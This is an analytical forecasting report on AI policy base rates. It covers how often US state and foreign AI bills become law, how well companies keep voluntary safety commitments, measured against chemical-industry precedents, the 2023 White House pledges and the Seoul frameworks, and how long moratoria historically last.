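About 12% of the AI bills introduced in US state legislatures in 2025 became law, several times the rate in Congress. Few of these laws placed duties on AI companies, and some of the most ambitious bills were vetoed or rewritten before they took effect. In parliaments where the government controls the agenda, government bills nearly always pass, while other members' bills seldom do.

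### Why counts of state bills differ

*2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for its clients, has the broadest count for 2025. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller set collected by the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* has the narrowest count of the three.

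| Bills counted in 2025 | Introduced | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything related to AI (MultiState) | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| About 20 categories of AI bill, to 20 October (Brookings) | 386 | 66 to 86 | 17% to 22% |
| Bills that could affect private companies' AI (Future of Privacy Forum) | 210 | 20 | 10% |

The Brookings range is an inference, because Denford and colleagues give full counts for only one of their three groups of bills.

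The largest total is nearly six times the smallest, mainly because the trackers include different kinds of bills. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* covers driverless cars, facial recognition, study committees and spending on AI education. The Future of Privacy Forum left out hundreds of bills that mention AI in passing, update criminal codes, support training or set up task forces, according to its fuller report, *The State of State AI 2025* (2025).

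Companion bills also affect the totals. MultiState counts both copies of a New York bill at introduction but only one if the proposal becomes law (*2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). Even if every such pair succeeded, the measured passage rate would be 50%.

Totals can also change after the year ends. In autumn 2024 MultiState was tracking 694 AI bills for that year, according to its article *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, but the firm's later figure is 635. A bill still pending in December 2025 had failed in the 21 states that required legislators to reintroduce bills in 2026. In the 23 states that let bills carry over, its outcome was not yet known, so it counts as censored.

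A forecaster calculating a pass rate should take the counts of laws and bills from the same tracker. Dividing MultiState's 144 laws by the Future of Privacy Forum's 210 bills, for example, would give a misleading rate of 69%.

### Which AI bills pass

Denford and colleagues sorted their bills into three themes. Of the 114 bills under "responsible governance", which they describe as mostly institution-building, 44 (38.6%) passed. The rate was 15.5% for "transparency and trust", the largest group, and even lower for "protection of the individual". They suspect governance bills meet little ideological resistance, while the others force legislators to choose between competing interests, such as those of health insurers and patients.

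These rates are provisional because about 80% of the transparency bills were still active when the data ended and could still pass. The Brookings data may also have missed some laws. An earlier analysis by the same team found that no bill against sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material had become law. MultiState, however, counted 67 deepfake laws in 2025, including a Texas law that requires websites to remove sexual deepfakes on reasonable request.

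Nearly half of the 144 laws MultiState counted were about deepfakes. Another 22 applied only to public bodies' use of AI, and 27 contained no requirements. Only 28 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI, and most of these covered a single profession or use. These 28 laws equal about 2% of the 1,208 bills introduced. The success rate for bills of this kind can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 1,208 contained similar duties.

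Bills that would have imposed broad duties on organisations using AI passed less often. MultiState found about a dozen such bills in 2025, and none of those aimed at algorithmic discrimination became law. Virginia's bill came closest, but the governor vetoed it.

### Which states pass them

Denford and colleagues compared combinations of six conditions to find out which states pass AI bills: income, success in reducing poverty, workforce skills, the business environment, the governor's party and how the state votes. Bills tended not to pass in states with weak business environments or low-skilled workforces. They also tended not to pass in rich states that lean Democratic, or where a Democratic governor faced a Republican-leaning electorate. Bills failed at higher rates in richer and better-educated states, which the researchers attribute to those states having more bills and more ambitious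 ones.

The explanations are speculative, and the method does not produce a probability that forecasters could use. Six conditions with two values each allow 64 combinations, more than there are states. A simpler comparison in the American Enterprise Institute's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later* has a similar result. Across the five most common subjects in 2025, New York considered 76 bills and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and passed more than a quarter. The number of AI bills in a state is therefore a poor guide to whether any one of them will pass.

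### The 2026 sessions

State legislators had introduced 1,561 AI bills by March 2026, already more than in all of 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). However, New York University counted only 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, according to Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The count for all of 2025 was 159.

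If the second half of 2026 adds laws in the same proportion as the second half of 2025 did, the year will end with about 143 laws. That would be roughly 9% of the bills introduced by March, down from MultiState's figures of 16% for 2024 and 12% for 2025. The 9% is rough because it mixes two trackers and leaves out bills introduced after March. Still, the decline resembles the one in Congress.

Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, were the most popular subject of 2026, but legislators had enacted only 14 of the more than 100 bills on them by July. By then 29 states had passed some AI law, down from 39 a year earlier. Babwah Brennen thinks that federal attempts to override state laws may have discouraged some of the other states, but finds no simple pattern by party or by how much federal broadband money was at stake.

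### Four bills from introduction to effect

A lot can happen to a bill after a legislature votes on it, as the best-known state AI bills show. Three of the four below concern frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The fourth, Colorado's, covered "high-risk" AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care.

| Bill | Introduced | Passed | Governor's decision | Outcome |
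|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | August 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Never law |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | Signed, September 2025 | In effect from January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025 | Signed, December 2025 | Amended in March 2026, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act | April 2024 | May 2024 | Signed, May 2024 | Postponed, then replaced before it took effect |

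SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 the next year, which Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* describes as a more limited version. SB 53 became law and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. California's frontier safety proposals therefore have a success rate of one in two if each bill is counted separately, or one in one if the two bills are counted as a single proposal that passed a year later with weaker terms.

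New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, took six months to sign the RAISE Act, which requires safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. She signed on the understanding that legislators would amend it, according to the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amendments became law on 27 March 2026 and limited the act to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026*. A forecasting question on whether New York would "enact the RAISE Act" in 2025 would resolve yes, although companies will have to follow the amended text.

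In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis signed the AI Act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect on 1 February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they agreed only to postpone the law to 30 June 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026.

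Colorado's replacement AI law drops the old law's requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a court has paused enforcement of both laws while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenges them, LawFuel reports.

The original Colorado act was due to take effect more than 20 months after it was signed, which gave opponents two years of legislative sessions to change it. For SB 53, the gap was three months. A long delay before a law applies is a reason to expect amendments, as with the EU's rules on high-risk AI.

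### Passage, signature and effect

These histories involve three rates: the share of bills that pass the legislature, the share of those that the governor signs, and the share of signed laws that take effect unchanged. Most trackers report only the first two, combined into a single enactment rate.

Governors sign most of what reaches them. In one recent year Newsom vetoed 13.4% of the 917 bills on his desk, according to figures that the lobbyist Chris Micheli compiled for LAist, so his signature rate was about 87%. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI bill has a 14% chance of passing the legislature, that the governor signs 87% of such bills, and that 60% of signed laws take effect unchanged. The chance that the bill takes effect as written is then:

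0.14 × 0.87 × 0.60 ≈ 0.07, or 7%.

The 60% is invented because nobody appears to have measured that share for AI laws. Of the three signed laws in the table, only SB 53 took effect as first signed, but these are famous cases, and a fight over amendments can help make a law famous. A ban on sharing sexual deepfakes is probably much more likely to take effect unchanged.

Vetoed AI bills sometimes return and become law. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people, calling it overly broad (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). A year later he signed a successor with the same central ban (Maxwell, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, 2026). SB 53 also followed a veto, so in two prominent cases Newsom signed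 a new AI bill within about 12 months of vetoing an earlier one. But LAist found that he vetoed several bills on other subjects for a second time, so these two cases do not justify expecting every vetoed AI bill to return successfully.

Frontier safety laws have spread slowly. By October 2026 three states had one, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois, the third, added a requirement that outside auditors check large developers every year. Babwah Brennen notes that a handful of states introduced similar bills in 2026 and that only Illinois was on course to enact one.

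### Parliaments where the government controls the agenda

In the UK, the government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and decides how the chamber spends most of its time. Bills from MPs who are not ministers, known as private members' bills, compete for debating time on about 13 Fridays a session. In the EU, only the European Commission can propose most laws. Members of the European Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal but cannot normally introduce their own.

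| Type of bill | Approximate share that becomes law | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| UK government bills | More than 90% | Under a year |
| UK private members' bills | 5% | Under a year, if they pass |
| European Commission proposals | 80% to 90% | 18 months, or more than three years if they need a second reading |

Individual AI proposals have varied widely around the EU's typical time to pass a law. The AI Act took just over three years, but the law that postponed parts of it took about seven months. In September 2022, the Commission proposed a directive on liability for harm caused by AI, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

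In these figures, a bill's sponsor is a better predictor of whether it passes than its subject is. A UK government bill is about 18 times as likely to pass as a private member's bill. In the Brookings data, governance bills were only two and a half times as likely to pass as transparency bills. Government bills pass more often partly because ministers can give them time and votes, and partly because ministers introduce only bills they expect to pass. Many of the private members' bills that pass also have government support.

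US states have no exact equivalent of a government bill, but a bill backed by legislative leaders and the governor comes close. The sponsors of Colorado's replacement law included the majority leaders of both chambers and the president of the Senate, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Leadership support alone was not enough, since one of those sponsors, Robert Rodriguez, had failed to get changes through in 2025. He succeeded after a working group that included the governor's office and the attorney general tried to break the deadlock.

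### The UK's promised AI bill

The UK's high success rate applies only once the government has introduced a bill. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the session, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The accompanying list of about 40 bills included none on AI, and the government had still not introduced one by the end of 2025.

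Applying the 90% rate to this promise would have produced a badly wrong forecast. A forecaster needed to estimate separately whether ministers would introduce a bill at all, and the bill's absence from the list was an early sign that they might not.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a private member's bill in November 2023 to create an AI regulator. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved later that month for the general election. He introduced it again in March 2025. Passing the Lords is weaker evidence that such a bill will become law than passing one chamber of the US Congress, because the government can still deny it time in the Commons.

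### South Korea's AI law

South Korea is a partial exception to the rule about sponsors. Members of its National Assembly introduce most bills, and its AI Basic Act grew out of their proposals. A committee merged 19 bills into one text, which the Assembly passed on 26 December 2024 with one vote against. The act supports the AI industry and also requires safeguards for high-impact systems and labels on some AI-generated content.

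Official statistics classify bills merged in this way as discarded, with their contents included in an alternative. Counting bills would therefore give 19 failures and one success, although all 19 contributed to the law.

The Assembly passed the act within seven months of its new term starting in May 2024. Members had introduced AI bills in the previous Assembly from 2020 onward, but those lapsed when its term ended. The law took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. The government said it would wait at least another year before imposing fines, so the date of the first penalty needs a separate forecast.

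## Do companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Companies usually take the visible steps they promise, such as publishing a policy. They are less reliable about more demanding steps, and companies that made promises have seldom improved much more than competitors that promised nothing. By the most detailed count, AI companies had given public evidence for about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. Like a country that signs a treaty, a company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway, and studies of older industries mostly measure whether promises changed what companies did.

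### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that such codes emerged only in industries the public distrusted. The chemical association required all its members to adopt Responsible Care. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own pollution targets and reported its own progress.

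King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using pollution reports from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the estimated norm for its size and branch of the industry.

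Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. King and Lenox found no sign that the programme helped, but they are cautious about concluding that it did harm, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with its own earlier record.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a fall in members' emissions alone would be weak evidence that the programme worked.

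Companies that join a programme may differ from those that stay out, which makes comparisons between them uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this in a study of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used the circumstances of an owner's other plants to predict whether it would join. Local pressure on a factory in New Jersey, for example, might persuade a company to join, but would not directly reduce pollution at its factory in Louisiana. Members' plants did not cut pollution relative to similar plants. In several versions of the analysis, their toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7% to 9% relative to the others, which is more than a typical year's decline. In the version they later published, the relative increase in toxic pollution was about 16%.

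### The 33/50 programme

From 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995. National releases reached the 50% target a year early. But that fall includes any cuts made in the three years before the programme began, and the national total includes companies that never joined.

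Studies comparing participants in the EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program with non-participants disagree. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that participants cut their releases more. According to Innes and Sam (2008), Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that this effect disappears after accounting for changes over time. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, used participation records for individual facilities instead of companies and found that participating facilities reduced releases significantly faster, although the effect was not uniform.

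In a 2008 meta-analysis, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled earlier studies comparing participants and non-participants in several voluntary environmental programmes. Overall, participants improved no more than non-participants, and they did worse in programmes where companies only monitored themselves.

Releases of the 17 chemicals halved by 1995, so a forecast of that fall would have been correct whether or not the programme worked. A forecaster judging whether a target will be met should therefore start with the existing trend and treat the promise as a small adjustment.

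### When has self-regulation worked better?

Self-regulation seems to work better when someone outside the industry can punish companies that break their promises. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that failure often harms a whole industry, which gives each company a reason to let others do the work. A careless company may also join a programme to look more responsible than it is.

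When King and Lenox wrote, the chemical association could expel members but had not expelled any for breaking the code. A board member described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The American Forest and Paper Association did expel companies for breaking its forestry code. Expulsion shows that an association enforces its rules, but it doesn't show that the rules improve anything.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects US nuclear plants on the industry's behalf. They cite Joseph Rees, who credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and they competed less with each other. There are also few leading AI companies,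 but they compete intensely.

The evidence for outside checks on compliance is weaker than King suggests in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. King lists impartial checks as one of two features of effective programmes, along with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory from 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* found no detectable average effect on emissions across 821 plants. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents in data from 1,136 facilities.

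An audit may achieve little if nothing happens to a company that fails it. But attention from a regulator can have an effect even when a company has promised nothing. When Ohio invited facilities to join a voluntary programme to cut toxic releases, the invitation significantly reduced their air emissions, whether or not they joined.

### AI companies' promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

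Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from their text. For every company and indicator, two researchers independently searched what the company had published by the end of 2024. They gave one point if this material showed that the company had done what the indicator required, and zero otherwise. A company's score is its share of the 30 points.

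| Companies or commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 52% |
| The seven that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| The eight that signed in September 2023 | 43% |
| Apple | 13% |
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest scores, at 83%. The paper's text also gives Microsoft 83%, but its group averages are consistent only with a Microsoft score of 67%.

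The first signatories had longer to act, but all the 2023 signatories had at least 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better. Several of the later companies mostly use or support other companies' models, so they had few model weights of their own to protect.

### What does a score of 52% mean?

The score measures public evidence, so a company that did the work but published nothing got a zero. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A zero is especially hard to interpret for the commitment on model weight security, because describing security measures in detail could help an attacker. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment, but some of them may have protected their weights.

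The true rate of compliance could therefore be well above 52%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that companies had in fact done a third of the things for which the researchers found no evidence. The rate would be:

0.52 + 0.48 × ⅓ = 0.68, or 68%.

Some scores are too generous, however. Nine companies got points for labelling audio and images although they had no models that produced either. Leaving out those points would lower the average to about 48%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although its platform's encryption prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

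Vague wording adds more uncertainty. The two researchers agreed on 76% of their initial scores, compared with about half expected from random guessing. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

Companies do better when judged by a looser standard. A year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*). Google, Microsoft and Meta, for instance, paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded important problems such as ways to get around a model's safeguards.

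Forecasters can reasonably use 52% as the base rate for whether a company will publish evidence that it has kept one part of a broad promise. It is the wrong figure for the chance that a company will keep a promise without publishing evidence. It is also the wrong figure for the chance that a company will keep all of its promises, as no company scored 100%.

### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

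At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made a promise that is easier to check when each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The company would not develop or release a model if it could not do so.

Four more companies signed later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 as having published a framework by the Paris summit. Ten of these were among the original 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were Magic and Nvidia. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that had not published one. About 60% of the companies were therefore on time, whereas only 7% of governments submitted their climate plans on time that month. Several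 companies published only in the last few days before the summit, so a forecaster who checked in mid-January would have seen a much lower rate.

The 60% includes xAI's framework, which was a draft. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months but took six.

Publishing a framework also does not prevent a company from changing it. The table lists some prominent revisions.

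| Company | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, and stopped tracking persuasion as a separate risk |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Narrowed the insider threats that its security had to withstand, shortly before releasing a model that required that security |
| Google | September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks |
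| Anthropic | February 2026 | Dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place |

Google's revision broadened its framework, while the other three loosened a requirement. But Anthropic's 2026 version also added regular public reports on risk, and OpenAI attached conditions to its new exception, including that it would publicly announce any use of the exception.

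Anthropic first promised in September 2023 to hold back training, so the promise lasted about two years and five months. A company can avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it before it becomes hard to keep. Measuring compliance with the current text would leave out such revisions, much as counting treaty violations leaves out lawful withdrawals. A forecasting question about a safety framework should therefore name the version, and a forecaster should separately estimate how likely the company is to revise it.

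Companies can also fall short of a framework's purpose without changing its text. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and did not publish a safety report on it until about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied. The commitments set no exact deadline for such a report.

### The White House accord of September 2026

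On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a new voluntary accord. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Some of the companies had already taken some of these steps. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

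Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it lists no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). It also had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The dates below come from Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

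| Deadline | Commitment | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Easy to announce, and an existing team might count |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Easy if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Easy, because the announcement is the commitment |
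| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Hard, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Hard to break, because the promise is only to aim for it |

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

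The Seoul deadline is the closest precedent for 31 December, since it also required companies to produce something visible by a fixed date. Its overall rate of 60% is probably too low here, because all six signatories of the accord, counting xAI's draft for SpaceX, published a Seoul framework on time. After s successes in n attempts, the general form of Laplace's rule gives a (s + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success on the next attempt. With six successes in six attempts, that is 7/8, or about 88%, for each company.

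The chance that all six meet the deadline is lower. If their decisions were independent, it would be:

0.875^6 ≈ 0.45, or 45%.

If the companies all succeeded or failed together, the chance that all of them succeed would be 88%. The answer is probably between that and the lower figure for independent outcomes, because the companies face the same date and the same pressure from the White House, but each has to sign its own contract with an auditor. The estimate also counts xAI's draft as a success, and counting it as a failure lowers the chance for each company to 75%. The estimate should be lower still if the question requires public proof from every company.

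The 2023 scores are a better guide to the standards due on 31 January. The five accord signatories that Wang and colleagues scored averaged 73%, but Meta and Nvidia scored zero for securing model weights, the commitment most like the new internal controls. Most of the six will probably say they have standards, but fewer are likely to publish enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

The record of Responsible Care is a reason to doubt that the accord will make AI safer, even if companies keep to it. Like the accord, that programme let companies set their own targets, and adding outside certification did not measurably reduce pollution or accidents. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. It does mention that the steps may later become law, and the task force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task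 force*), which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. If Congress or the commission made the threat of legislation or lawsuits credible, the accord would resemble the nuclear industry's programme more than the chemical industry's, and forecasters would have more reason to expect companies to keep to it after the first deadlines pass.

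## How long do moratoria last, and how do they end?

Moratoria tend to either end within six years or last for decades. Of the 13 in the table below, seven ended within six years, one ended after about 32 years, and five were still running at the end of 2025. The median is 5.6 years, but adding or dropping two cases can move it to anywhere between about five and 32 years.

A halt's length runs from the date it took effect until whoever imposed it lifted it or someone it covered resumed the activity. A plus sign marks a halt still in effect at the end of 2025, when the count stops.

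| Halt | Imposed by | Start | End | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments | Scientists | July 1974 | February 1975 | 0.6 | Replaced by rules |
| Experiments to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily | Scientists | January 2012 | January 2013 | 1.0 | Replaced by rules |
| Fetal tissue transplant research | US government, as funder | March 1988 | January 1993 | 4.8 | Lifted by a new president |
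| Gain-of-function research | US government, as funder | October 2014 | December 2017 | 3.2 | Replaced by rules |
| US, British and Soviet nuclear tests | Government promises | October 1958 | September 1961 | 2.8 | Broken by the Soviet Union |
| French nuclear tests | Government promise | April 1992 | September 1995 | 3.4 | Ended by a new president |
| New genetically modified (GM) crops in the EU | Group of national governments | October 1998 | May 2004 | 5.6 | Replaced by rules |
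| US nuclear tests | National law, then presidents | October 1992 | – | 33.2+ | Still running |
| Heritable genome editing in the US | National law | December 2015 | – | 10.0+ | Still running |
| New nuclear plants in Wisconsin | State law | 1984 | April 2016 | 32 | Repealed |
| New nuclear plants in California | State law | June 1976 | – | 49.6+ | Still running |
| Commercial whaling | Treaty body | January 1986 | – | 40.0+ | Still running, with defections |
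| Antarctic mining | Treaty members | October 1977 | – | 48.2+ | Made an indefinite ban in 1998 |

### Halts by scientists and funders

Scientists observed a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA research, although they had no power to stop one another. In 1973, researchers put antibiotic resistance genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking others to stop such work until experts had assessed the dangers. Many scientists protested, but all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

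About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume under strict precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in July 1976, so the halt lasted seven months or two years, depending on whether it ended with the conference or the guidelines. It was unusually easy to keep. Grace notes in a case study of the conference that the technology was only a few years old. The NIH also paid for most of the work and could withdraw its money.

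The researchers who halted the H5N1 experiments in 2012 planned to stop for 60 days but waited a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments, which alter pathogens to change their abilities. The moratorium covered work on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). The government resumed funding in December 2017, after the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals. A funding moratorium does not cover work that others pay for, and a newly elected president can end it, as Clinton did for fetal tissue research two days after taking office.

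### Government promises

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, and the Soviet Union accepted. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* reports that the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union then went nearly three years without a full-scale test. The JFK Library dates the start to November, and the Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of that month. France, which had made no such commitment, tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

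By 1961 the US military also wanted to resume nuclear testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the halt was delaying weapons development, while Secretary of State Dean Rusk had misgivings about abandoning it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviet Union tested first, on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. "Broken" is a slightly harsh label for how this moratorium ended, since Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing.

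France's halt ended when Jacques Chirac succeeded François Mitterrand as president and ordered a final series of tests.

The EU's halt on GM crops was informal. Several national governments blocked new approvals, and in 1999 five of them declared that they would keep doing so until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and approved a type of GM sweetcorn for import in May 2004.

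### Laws and treaties

The current US moratorium on nuclear testing began as a nine-month pause that Congress imposed in 1992, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021). In July 1993 President Clinton extended it to September 1994 on condition that no other country tested. China tested in October 1993, but Clinton extended the moratorium again, according to a chronology by the Congressional Research Service (2003).

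The law also prohibited US tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, which lifted the prohibition, so the halt has depended on presidential policy ever since. The halt is now under more strain than at any time since it began. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. The United States also accuses China of a small secret test in 2020, which China denies. The halt was still holding in October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). But the Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that US officials dismissed the norm against testing as an illusion that month.

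An order to resume U.S. nuclear testing would not end the halt immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) puts the time needed to prepare a test at 24 to 36 months, though a president could shorten this by waiving safety and environmental rules. A forecaster should therefore treat the order and the test itself as separate events.

The whaling moratorium, an amendment to an international convention, set all commercial catch limits at zero and required the International Whaling Commission to consider other limits by 1990, according to the commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*. The limits are still zero, but some countries hunt anyway. Norway formally objected to the ban, so it was never bound by it, and has hunted commercially since 1993. Iceland rejoined the commission in 2002 with a reservation and resumed hunting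 in 2006, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. Japan left the commission in 2019 and now hunts in its own waters. But the vast majority of countries have stopped, according to Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026).

Members of the Antarctic Treaty agreed in 1977 not to mine while they negotiated rules for mining. They completed a convention in 1988 that would have allowed regulated mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. They then negotiated an environmental protocol that bans mining indefinitely, and it took effect in January 1998. Because nobody has been allowed to mine since 1977, the table lists this as one continuous halt.

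California and Wisconsin banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had a way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. The government still has none, but Wisconsin's legislators eventually repealed their ban anyway. The US halt on heritable genome editing, meaning changes to embryos that later generations would inherit, depends on a clause in Congress's annual spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials. The halt would lapse if Congress left the clause out.

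The announced length of a halt is a poor guide to how long it will last. The first US suspension of nuclear tests was meant to last a year and lasted almost three, and the pause that began in 1992 was planned for nine months and has lasted 34 years. One reason is that somebody has to take responsibility for resuming. But halts can end early. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months and lifted the suspension after less than five.

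### Working out the survival curve

Leaving out the five halts still running would give a median of only 3.3 years. The survival curve below includes them as censored cases. Multiplying the shares of halts that survived each of the first three endings, for example, gives:

12/13 × 11/12 × 10/11 = 10/13 ≈ 0.77, or 77%.

| Years since start | Running just before | Share that survived this ending | Share still running |
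|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13 | 12/13 | 92% |
| 1.0 | 12 | 11/12 | 85% |
| 2.8 | 11 | 10/11 | 77% |
| 3.2 | 10 | 9/10 | 69% |
| 3.4 | 9 | 8/9 | 62% |
| 4.8 | 8 | 7/8 | 54% |
| 5.6 | 7 | 6/7 | 46% |
| 32 | 5 | 4/5 | 37% |

The number running falls from six to five between the last two rows because the genome editing halt is censored at 10 years. The median is 5.6 years, where the curve crosses 50%. The curve stays at 37% after 32 years because no moratorium has ended later than that.

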